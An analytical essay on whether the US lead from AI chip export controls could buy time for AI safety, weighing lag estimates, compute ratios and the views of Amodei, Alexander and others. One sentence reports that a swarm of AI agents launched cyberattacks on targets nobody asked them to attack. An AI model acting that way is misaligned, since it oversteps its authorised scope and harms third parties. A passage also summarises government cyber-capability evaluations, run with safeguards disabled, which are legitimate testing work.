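# Spending a US Compute Lead from Chip Export Controls on AI Safety

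## What do the chip controls do, and how is the lead supposed to pay for safety?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. The officials who wrote the rules wanted to keep an American lead in a technology with military uses. People who worry about AI itself have given a second reason for the rules. They argue that advanced AI may endanger the country that builds it as well as that country's rivals, and that testing it properly or developing it more slowly takes time. If the controls keep American developers well ahead, those developers could use some of their lead to be careful and still arrive first, whereas in a close race they would have little time to spare.

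That summary combines several claims, and the people who make the argument disagree about how much of the lead to spend and on what.

### Why compute matters

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models, and also the amount of calculation these provide. A model acquires its abilities in training, when thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to fit huge amounts of data. More calculation tends to produce a more capable model, and the trend is regular enough that developers plan around it. Most past gains in capability came from using more compute, according to *2028* (2026), a paper on US-Chinese competition by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers.

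Running a finished model also takes compute, so a company short of chips has to choose between serving its users and training its next model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China, that training and running models had begun to overlap. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model in two stages, and the second involved both kinds of work, so a chip suited only to running models could have helped to make a new one.

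The least obvious use of chips is research. Developers find better training methods by running experiments, which require chips. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Anthropic argues that these methods cannot replace compute, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and so find more improvements. The effect grows as AI models take over part of the research, because those models also need chips to run. Using AI to build more capable AI is called recursive self-improvement, and it may speed up progress with each generation of models.

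Talent, data and published methods also matter, but governments have less control over them. Chips are physical goods, and a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability reached so far) needs a great many of them. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the controls were not designed to stop a company from collecting a few tens of thousands of chips. He estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 and assumed that some were smuggled. A million chips would be harder to collect because they would cost tens of billions of dollars.

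### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The first rules, issued on October 7, 2022, restricted exports to China of high-performance chips, especially those for AI, and of the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department would refuse licence applications by default, a policy known as a presumption of denial. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could no longer sell China its two flagship products, the A100 and the H100. To stop companies in other countries from filling the gap, US officials used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made anywhere in the world with American inputs or know-how. The Wire China's history of the controls quotes one analyst who was surprised that the US would sell China no AI chips "at all".

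That turned out to be too strong. The 2022 rules limited the combination of a chip's computing power and its bandwidth, which is how fast it can exchange data with other chips. Nvidia kept the computing power, cut the bandwidth, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and the H800. Training a large model needs constant traffic between chips, so the slower links should have made training harder. But Amodei said that Anthropic noticed quite early that developers could work around them.

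In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned the A800 and H800 and changed the limits to prevent this workaround. It also extended the restrictions to the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China. Nvidia could still sell a weaker chip in China, the H20, which Amodei described as unsuitable for training but good for running models. The US government has both tightened and loosened the limits since then.

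Controls on equipment take effect more slowly than controls on chips, but their effects last longer. A stock of chips can train many models, and a factory can keep producing chips. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei ranked equipment as the most serious danger, followed by chips and then models. The Dutch and Japanese governments, whose companies make some of the essential machines, agreed in January 2023 to follow the US controls, though their own rules stayed looser.

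According to Anthropic, US export law as of May 2026 covered the sale of chips but not remote access, which means renting controlled chips in a data centre outside China.

The chip controls did not begin as a safety policy. Three weeks before the first rules appeared, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in technologies such as semiconductors. "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible," he said. Under the safety argument, the United States would instead give up some of its lead on purpose, which requires a way to estimate how large the lead is.

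### Three ways to measure a lead

People who discuss the American lead move between three quantities that are easy to confuse. An invented example separates them.

Suppose the best Chinese model today can do what the best American model could do eight months ago, and American developers have access to ten times as much compute as Chinese developers. The *capability lag* is then eight months, and the *compute ratio* is 10. The *catch-up time* is the number of months Chinese developers would need to match the Americans if the Americans stopped improving their models. It can't be calculated from the lag and the ratio alone. It would be eight months if Chinese developers progressed at the pace the Americans did, sixteen if a chip shortage held them to half that pace, and four if learning from finished American models let them go twice as fast.

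A pause is a complete halt, even a temporary one, to work that makes frontier models more capable. Most proposals are for something milder that supporters call pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI below full speed without stopping. In the example, suppose the Chinese developers keep up the Americans' old pace while the Americans drop to half of it. The two sides then draw level after sixteen months, instead of eight under a pause. The Americans do eight months' worth of development in that time, so pacing delays them by the same eight months as a pause but spreads the delay over a longer period.

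All three measures also depend on what one counts. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead in, since the United States might have the best model at mathematics while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. The safety argument mostly concerns the most capable models, because its supporters fear those.

### The argument in five premises

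Written out, the case for spending a chip-control lead on safety looks like this:

1. The controls hold down the compute available to Chinese developers.
2. Having less compute keeps Chinese models behind American ones.
3. The United States can slow down by less than its lead and stay ahead.
4. The time gained reduces the risk from AI.
5. Someone with the power to slow development will in fact use the lead that way.

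In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the compute shortage at Chinese AI companies to both the export controls and limited capital. Only the part of the compute gap that the controls caused can count in their favour.

The argument that fewer chips lead to weaker models also assumes that Chinese developers cannot make up the shortfall in other ways. They might use their chips more efficiently or benefit from diffusion, the spread of methods and capabilities from the leader to the follower. Diffusion can happen, for example, through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or through the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

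Whether the US can slow down and stay ahead depends on catch-up time, although people usually answer the question with the capability lag. Months of delay improve safety only if researchers use them to finish work they could not have finished otherwise, and developers apply the results.

The last premise is that the companies and the government will have the will and organisation to use the lead, which gives them room to act but does not make them do so. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) sets out what pacing would require in practice. The companies would have to agree on what counts as paced development, whether in terms of capabilities, compute or how they divide their resources, and then find a way to check on one another. The government would have to remove legal obstacles to this coordination and bind any company that refused to join.

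The safety argument needs all five premises, but the controls may be justified even if some of them are false. Sullivan's reasons for holding China back would be just as good or bad if every American company went on at full speed. Someone can therefore support the controls on military grounds and be indifferent to the safety argument, and rejecting that argument doesn't show that the controls are a mistake.

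### Who makes the argument, and how much of the lead they would spend

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei started his version with an argument made by opponents of American safety legislation, that China will jump ahead if the US slows itself down. He called that argument "absolutely correct", but he still wanted some protection against the dangers of the systems that American companies build. He saw no great difficulty in restraining those companies, because one law can bind them all. With no law binding both countries, the US and China would have to agree to hold back, and he doubted they would without far stronger evidence of danger than anyone then had.

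That left two ways of staying ahead, going faster or holding China back. Going faster uses up the time that care requires, so the chip controls aim to hold China back instead. If the US were two years ahead, Amodei said, it could perhaps spend six months making sure that its own systems were safe, which would leave eighteen months in reserve. He offered this as a guess and added that it "may be futile".

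In an older form of the argument, a longer lead helps safety even if nobody decides to spend it. *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness essays, states, "Every month of lead will matter for safety too." The reasoning is that a tight race forces every competitor to throw caution aside, so a longer lead makes room for caution by easing the pressure.

Anthropic made this argument in May 2026. It said that with Chinese developers close behind, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, and thought it might be possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if Washington closed the loopholes in the chip rules and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. It is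 less clear how that lead would make AI safer. In the better of its two scenarios for 2028, the US is 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing", so the US is not giving up any of its lead to slow down. Anthropic expects the lead to give democracies time to set rules for AI and more influence over what China does about safety, but the scenario includes no planned slowdown.

Anthropic also has money at stake. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointing out that the company competes with Chinese open models. Rules that leave Chinese developers short of chips, or that stop them from distilling Claude, protect its sales. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times ran the headline *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Americans have raised the issue too. Karpf (2026),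 in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and a general slowdown tends to benefit whoever is ahead. The company has since listed, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published a second essay on the subject, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic's financial interest does not make its argument wrong, and people outside the company make the same argument, but it is a good reason to look for other evidence on the size of the lead and the effect of the controls.

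The safety laws that Scott Alexander considered would use up much less of the lead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he put the ratio of US to Chinese compute at about 10 and estimated that this was worth one to two years. The laws then under discussion mainly required large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties. He estimated that the testing would cost $25 million, at most 0.1% of the perhaps $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train a coming model. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the full cost closer to 1%. He added another 1% for outside audits and a way of verifying where chips are, which he expected to be demanded next. Together, these costs would reduce a compute ratio of 10 to about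 9.8.

By his own conversion, the drop from 10 to 9.8 shortens the US lead by only three to six days, if each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time.

Alexander compared this with the effect of selling chips, using projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the compute that each country would add in 2026. The US would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate. If Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China the advanced chips then under discussion, the US would add only about twice as much. By the same conversion as before, going from 10 times to twice as much would shorten the US lead by eight to seventeen months. So a person who opposes safety rules because the US might lose the race, but favours chip sales, is objecting to a loss of days while accepting a loss of months. Alexander named David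 Sacks, the White House adviser on AI at the time, as someone who held both positions.

The charge of inconsistency is strong when applied to the rules whose cost Alexander estimated. It has little bearing on a pause or a long slowdown, which would delay development by months rather than take a percentage of the training budget. Alexander did not claim otherwise, and he noted that most people who want a pause want one that China joins.

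By September 2026, Amodei was asking for a more demanding kind of restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees, that companies and governments in democracies coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He stated explicitly that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. He thought an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

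In this version, Amodei said any slowdown among American companies should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian countries, as quoted by a critic in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). He warned that if they slowed down by more than that, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead without taking the same precautions. In 2025 he had spoken of using a quarter of a hypothetical lead, but now the limit was the whole of the actual lead. Anthropic had put that lead at several months or more, which may well be less than the year or two he wanted. Making up any shortfall would take a longer lead, an agreement with China, or both.

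In the same essay, Amodei also urged Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling, remote access and distillation. He wrote that these measures, if done well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, supports both safety measures and export controls. Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed legislation that would include a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a shorter waiting period itself. Amodei wrote that the US should seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also considered the American lead large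 enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that he backed three bills to tighten the chip rules.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, gives the lead a smaller role. It prefers Plan A, a slowdown that the US and China agree on and verify. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the plan would spread the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) over many years, "maybe a decade or so". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wrote on December 1 that the US should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate.

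Plan B applies only if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race regardless. American developers would then resume work "as slowly as possible without losing to China", while the US looked for ways to slow China down as well. This would use up as much of the American lead as is safe, and chip controls could help by making that lead longer. Lifland does not expect that to be enough. The group thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and the American lead is much shorter than that.

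## How many months ahead are US models?

In late 2026, published estimates of the American lead ranged from about three months to about eight. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated on December 3 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best public American models. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, found a gap about twice as long, but looked only at cybersecurity and at GLM-5.3, a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai. Also in October, Jake Sullivan told a Harvard audience that the lead was probably "somewhere in the order of six months or so" (*Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, Harvard Crimson, 2026).

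Sullivan's figure is a well-informed opinion. The other two are calculations, and both can be right because they compare different models on different skills.

### How to work out a lag

Raschka takes the follower's score on a test and counts the days since a public model from the leader first scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, so the lag that day was 64 days. By December 3 no open-weight model had beaten Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

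Part of any lag is therefore waiting time. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about 100 days after Kimi K3. If its next model takes as long and no other Chinese developer releases a better one first, the lag will peak at about 164 days without any change in either country's rate of progress.

Small errors in a model's score can also become large errors in the estimated lead. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standardized tests) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 when it came out in December 2025, and OpenAI's o3 had passed that score seven and a half months earlier. But Epoch's margin of error for DeepSeek-V3.2 covered scores from about 141 to 147. A score at the top of that range would match Grok 4, which was less than five months old, while one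 at the bottom would match o3-mini, which was ten months old.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines results from many tests using item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method assumes that each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model succeeds with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance of solving the task. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It can then look for an older American model of similar ability. CAISI (2026) used this method to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in May, with the same ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.

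### Why the choice of test matters so much

CAISI calculated that DeepSeek's own published results for V4 Pro would make the model about as capable as American models only two months old. But DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

Some of the disagreement comes from tests so easy that every good model gets a nearly perfect score. On one set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. But on PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%.

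CAISI wrote PortBench itself and keeps the tasks private. This matters because developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally include its questions in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open-weight models eight to ten months behind on the private ones but four to six months behind on the public ones. It also notes that private tests may understate Chinese models' abilities, because testers often rent the models from third-party hosts to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro itself and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores, and it still found an eight-month lag.

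Artificial Analysis showed this even more clearly when it revised its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, in late October 2026. The new version has more private questions and adds real software engineering, scientific research tasks and harder reasoning. 祁 (Qi, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why Are American Models Ahead Again?"), reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the old version and 12th on the new one. It scored 47, against 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. In July, the top three models, including Kimi K3, had been within three points of each other (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026).

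Kimi did not get worse in October. Its fall of eight places doesn't show how many months behind it is, because a model's rank depends on how many models the leaders publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now hold almost all of the top ten places, and any of them can push Kimi down by releasing another version. To convert the 18-point gap into months, someone would have to work out when an American model would first have scored 47 on the new questions.

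Qi, who runs an AI business in China, nevertheless thinks the revision was an improvement. He argues that a model's ability to work alone for a long time on hard problems is what matters now, and that the old questions may have hidden a gap that already existed. He is probably right as far as the safety argument is concerned, because people who want to slow AI down mostly worry about models that can do research or carry out attacks by themselves. A test of those abilities therefore deserves more weight than a test of general knowledge.

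### One model, several lags: Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Within a week, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Some benchmark results supported this. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own announcement and found K3 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and ahead of Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, but K3 also came second on a private test of office work, with 1543 points to Fable 5's 1574 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026).

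Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's CAISI tested K3's ability to attack computers and got a very different result. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

In the first test, each model received 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and had to turn them into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average. K3 never did, though it got further than the previous best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed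 the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven.

The assessment doesn't convert these results into months, but Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, did in the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. He interpreted them as showing that K3 was about six months behind in cybersecurity. He put the overall American lead at six to eight months. The cybersecurity figure is uncertain because the agencies called their results preliminary and estimated K3's overall cyber ability from the browser test alone.

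K3 was close to the best American model at office work but about six months behind at breaking into computers. By Raschka's count, it was 95 days behind on the Progress Index when its weights came out. Distillation could be one reason K3 was stronger in some areas than others, since it may pass on some skills better than others.

The same thing happens within cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks that each test one skill, and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks, though AISI had fewer long tests and trusted them less. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, outscored Anthropic's Mythos 5 by 84.5% to 83.8% at detecting software flaws, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It trailed by 54.4% to 78.0% at building working attacks.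 These examples suggest that Chinese models come closest on short, well-defined tasks. K3 is an exception in office work, where it spent nearly an hour on the average task and still came second.

### Which models count

Many of these estimates cover only open-weight models, though people often quote them as if they covered all Chinese models. This makes little difference today because the strongest known Chinese models are mostly open-weight. Closed Chinese models have sometimes scored barely higher than open-weight ones. In 2025, Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 145.28 on Epoch's index, and an open-weight Qwen model from two months earlier scored 145.26.

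The difference matters more for earlier years, because some of the leading open-weight models were American. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the frontier in 2024, but that gap doesn't measure how far behind China was. American open-weight models have since fallen behind Chinese ones, so the American lead is in closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, about three months further back than Kimi.

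Unreleased models make the lead harder to measure. Raschka counts from the date a model becomes publicly available and warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, for defensive work, so it would not count under his rule. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Counting from the announcement, DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than eleven months behind instead of seven and a half, although the released o3 may not have been identical to the announced one.

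Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the gap between the best internal models is wider than the public gap only if American companies hold theirs back for longer. Mythos Preview suggests that they sometimes do, but outsiders can't measure this well. The internal gap is the one that matters most for a slowdown, because a slowdown would start from American companies' best models, released or not.

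### Looking back and looking forward

People often use the lag to predict when China will match today's best American model, assuming that catching up will take as long as it did last time.

Cybersecurity offers a test of that assumption, and there AISI's range of four to seven months was a reasonable forecast. The range came from comparisons with American models released by February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match them. If the old lag had held, a match would have come between August and November. In late September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was, like Mythos Preview, strong at building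 complete attacks without human help. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Barry's figure of six to seven months is similar.

The 93-day lag may be a poor guide to how long a Chinese developer will take to match Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the Progress Index, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. Between June and September the best public American score rose from roughly 323 to 337, or 14 points in 84 days. At that rate a Chinese developer would need about six months to cover the 31 points, twice the 93-day lag. The rate is very rough because it comes from only two releases, but a short lag measured just after the leader has made a big jump probably understates how long the follower will take to catch up.

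### Has the gap narrowed?

Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the US lead has averaged seven months and never exceeded 14. According to Chow, some experts thought the US was three years or more ahead when the controls began in 2022, but that was a guess and doesn't fit well with Epoch's measurements. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

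For the period since then, the fairest comparison is between results from the same evaluator at different dates.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka: open-weight models on the Progress Index, on the day of release | 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) | 95 days (Kimi K3, July 2026), then 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |
| Epoch AI: open-weight models on its Capabilities Index | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (average since January 2026, published in May) |
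| AISI: open-weight models in cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months (models released January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (models released April to June 2026) |
| CAISI: ability across all its tests | about 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026) | about 6 months (GLM-5.2, July 2026) |

Three of the four lags got shorter, though the last row compares models released only about two months apart. Epoch's lag got slightly longer. None of these series shows the large widening that the new Artificial Analysis ranking might suggest. However, only Raschka's continues past the summer, and it doesn't use the new questions.

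A lag that stays the same in months can still mean a growing gap in ability, because the frontier is moving faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the two years to late 2025 as over the two years before. If that pace has continued, a six-month lag now represents almost twice as much progress as it did in 2023. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the same index in November, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend, so the frontier may have sped up again.

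Some people expect the lag to grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a figure of "up to nine months" and links it to the export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That figure is the upper end of a possible future lag, so it doesn't contradict Raschka's 93 days. CAISI measured a lag of eight months as recently as May, and Chinese models could easily fall that far behind again if their next releases are late.

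A defensible range for the US lead in public models at the end of 2026 is three to eight months. The low end comes from a broad index on which American and Chinese models have both improved quickly, and the high end from CAISI's result in May and McGuire's estimate in July. The best single figure is about six months, because results on the tests most relevant to dangerous abilities cluster around it. The lead in unreleased models could be a few months longer, but there is too little evidence to estimate it.

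## How large is the US compute lead, and how much of it comes from the controls?

Recent estimates give the United States six to nine times as much AI compute as China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, put the ratio at about 9 in October. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, put it at about 6 and projected a peak of 7 in 2027 if Washington takes a more transactional line with Beijing. In November, Dan Wang wrote "roughly seven times" in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

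Older estimates of the US lead are lower. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that the US had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, projected 14.3 million AI chips for the US at the end of 2025 and 4.6 million for China, a ratio of about 3 to 1.

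The American lead has probably grown somewhat, but these numbers are not evidence that it has tripled, because most of the spread among them comes from differences in what each author counted.

### What counts as China's compute

CSIS counted chips, and Chinese chips are on average much weaker. The usual correction is to divide each chip's peak operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then add up the results to get a total in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this with data from Epoch AI. Nvidia's H20, the weakened chip made for China, equals 0.15 of an H100, and Huawei's two main chips equal about 0.34 and 0.77.

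The 4.6 million chips CSIS counted for China were mostly of these kinds, and at ChinaTalk's conversion rates they equal roughly 1.9 million H100s. CSIS acknowledged that the gap in performance was wider than the gap in chip numbers. Its Chinese total was also a projection that included 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, whereas ChinaTalk later counted about 1.5 million H20s sold before sales stopped in April 2025.

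A newer Epoch AI analysis shows the same effect. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but about 10% of the computing power, yam News, a Taiwanese news site, reported in October 2026. The US has acquired 72% of the computing power added since 2022, so the US-to-China ratio by performance is about 7. The US share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026, which is the best evidence that the lead is still growing.

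The treatment of smuggled and rented chips matters almost as much. ChinaTalk added up every route by which Chinese companies get compute and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and a colleague who worked backwards from what Chinese models need reached nearly the same total independently. Epoch AI's figures imply about 15 million for the US (75% of a world total of 20 million). Dividing one by the other gives a different ratio depending on which Chinese chips go in:

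| Chips counted as China's | Chinese total, in H100-equivalents | US-China ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China | 1.4 million | 11 |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 8 |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 5 |

These figures are rough. ChinaTalk's 90% range for the full Chinese total is 1.8 to 4.8 million, which would put the last ratio anywhere from 3 to 8. Smuggling is one source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, while ChinaTalk estimates 452,000. Rental is even harder to measure, and ChinaTalk calls it "the mother of all uncertainties".

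Rhodium's ratio is lower than Parrack's at least partly because Rhodium compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is. This excludes American companies' data centres abroad but includes the chips Chinese companies rent abroad, and both choices make the American lead look smaller.

Rhodium's denominator is the right one for the safety argument, because a model trained on rented chips in Malaysia is just as capable as one trained in Shanghai. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But most of the data traffic during training is between chips inside the data centre, so the distance to China shouldn't matter much. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle. A US rule issued in November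 2026 restricts this kind of rental, and if it works, the ratio should move from the figure in the bottom row of the table towards the one in the middle row.

Measuring in H100-equivalents can understate or overstate China's compute. The H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth and may be better than an H100 at running finished models, according to ChinaTalk, so a ratio based on raw computing power understates China's ability to serve users. But nobody outside China has established whether Huawei's chips deliver their advertised performance. I would not trust any of these ratios to the nearest whole number, but about 6 is a reasonable figure for late 2026.

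### One company against another

Parrack estimates that a leading US developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, far less than the 9-to-1 ratio between the two countries. This implies that the Chinese developer's share of its country's compute is about 2.6 times the US developer's share of US compute.

So many organisations want American compute that each gets only a small share. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, and that much of the big owners' compute serves other customers and purposes. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosures about its electricity capacity that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at that time. That is around 11% of the American total.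 Anthropic had significantly less, though probably more than a million.

OpenAI, one of the best-supplied AI developers in the world, had less compute than all Chinese companies combined, so China could close the gap by pooling its chips. CSIS argued that China only needed to concentrate enough chips for one developer to match the Americans, which made national totals the wrong measure. It thought China could already assemble the 100,000 chips used in the largest American training runs of the time, and could possibly keep up as those runs grew to 300,000 or 500,000. It expected pooling to stop working eventually, because a single frontier model might need millions of chips by 2030.

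The AI Futures Project considered a scenario in which China puts two-thirds of its compute into one national project while American compute stays spread across companies. The Chinese project would then have 10% of the world's compute and the leading American company 15% to 20%, so the US would still lead, but only by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

The figures for the end of 2025 are less favourable to the US. A Chinese project with two-thirds of ChinaTalk's total for China would have had 1.9 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI. Rented chips would be hard to pool, because they are spread across many data centres owned by others. Without the rented chips, the project would have had about 1.2 million, and OpenAI would have led by a factor of 1.4. In either case, pooling would remove most of the company-level lead.

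Parrack argues that if China devoted half its compute to research and development, the US could match that amount and still have about 17 times as much as China left for everything else. This is right for the country as a whole, since if the US has 9 units of compute and China has 1, the US uses half a unit and keeps 8.5, while China keeps 0.5. But Parrack also writes that each American frontier developer could match the Chinese effort with a small fraction of its own compute, and that looks wrong for OpenAI. At a ratio of 9 to 1, half of China's compute is about 6% of the American total, or roughly half of OpenAI's compute.

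The answer is more convincing for a company with Google's resources. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, more than twice ChinaTalk's total for China, although they use much of it for work outside their AI labs. American companies with less compute would have to pool their chips too, or the government would have to arrange it.

Pooling would also require Beijing to take chips away from companies that use them to serve customers, and to make several generations of Nvidia and Huawei hardware work together. China's existing scheme for sharing compute, a national network launched in 2022, was small, with a 2025 target equal to about 75,000 H100s at CSIS's conversion rate. There is little sign that China has already pooled its chips, but it could do so in response to an American slowdown.

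### What the ratio would be without the controls

American companies would have more compute than Chinese ones even without export controls, because they spend far more. The AI Futures Project cites public reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. At that ratio, if both sides could buy the same chips at the same prices, American companies would add about four times as much compute. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba, which planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, with Microsoft, which spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

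The controls add to the US lead by making compute more expensive for Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that these companies paid around 60% more for compute than they would have without sanctions. If the same money had bought 60% more compute, the US lead in 2024 would have been about 3 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. By these estimates, the difference in spending contributed more to the lead than the controls did.

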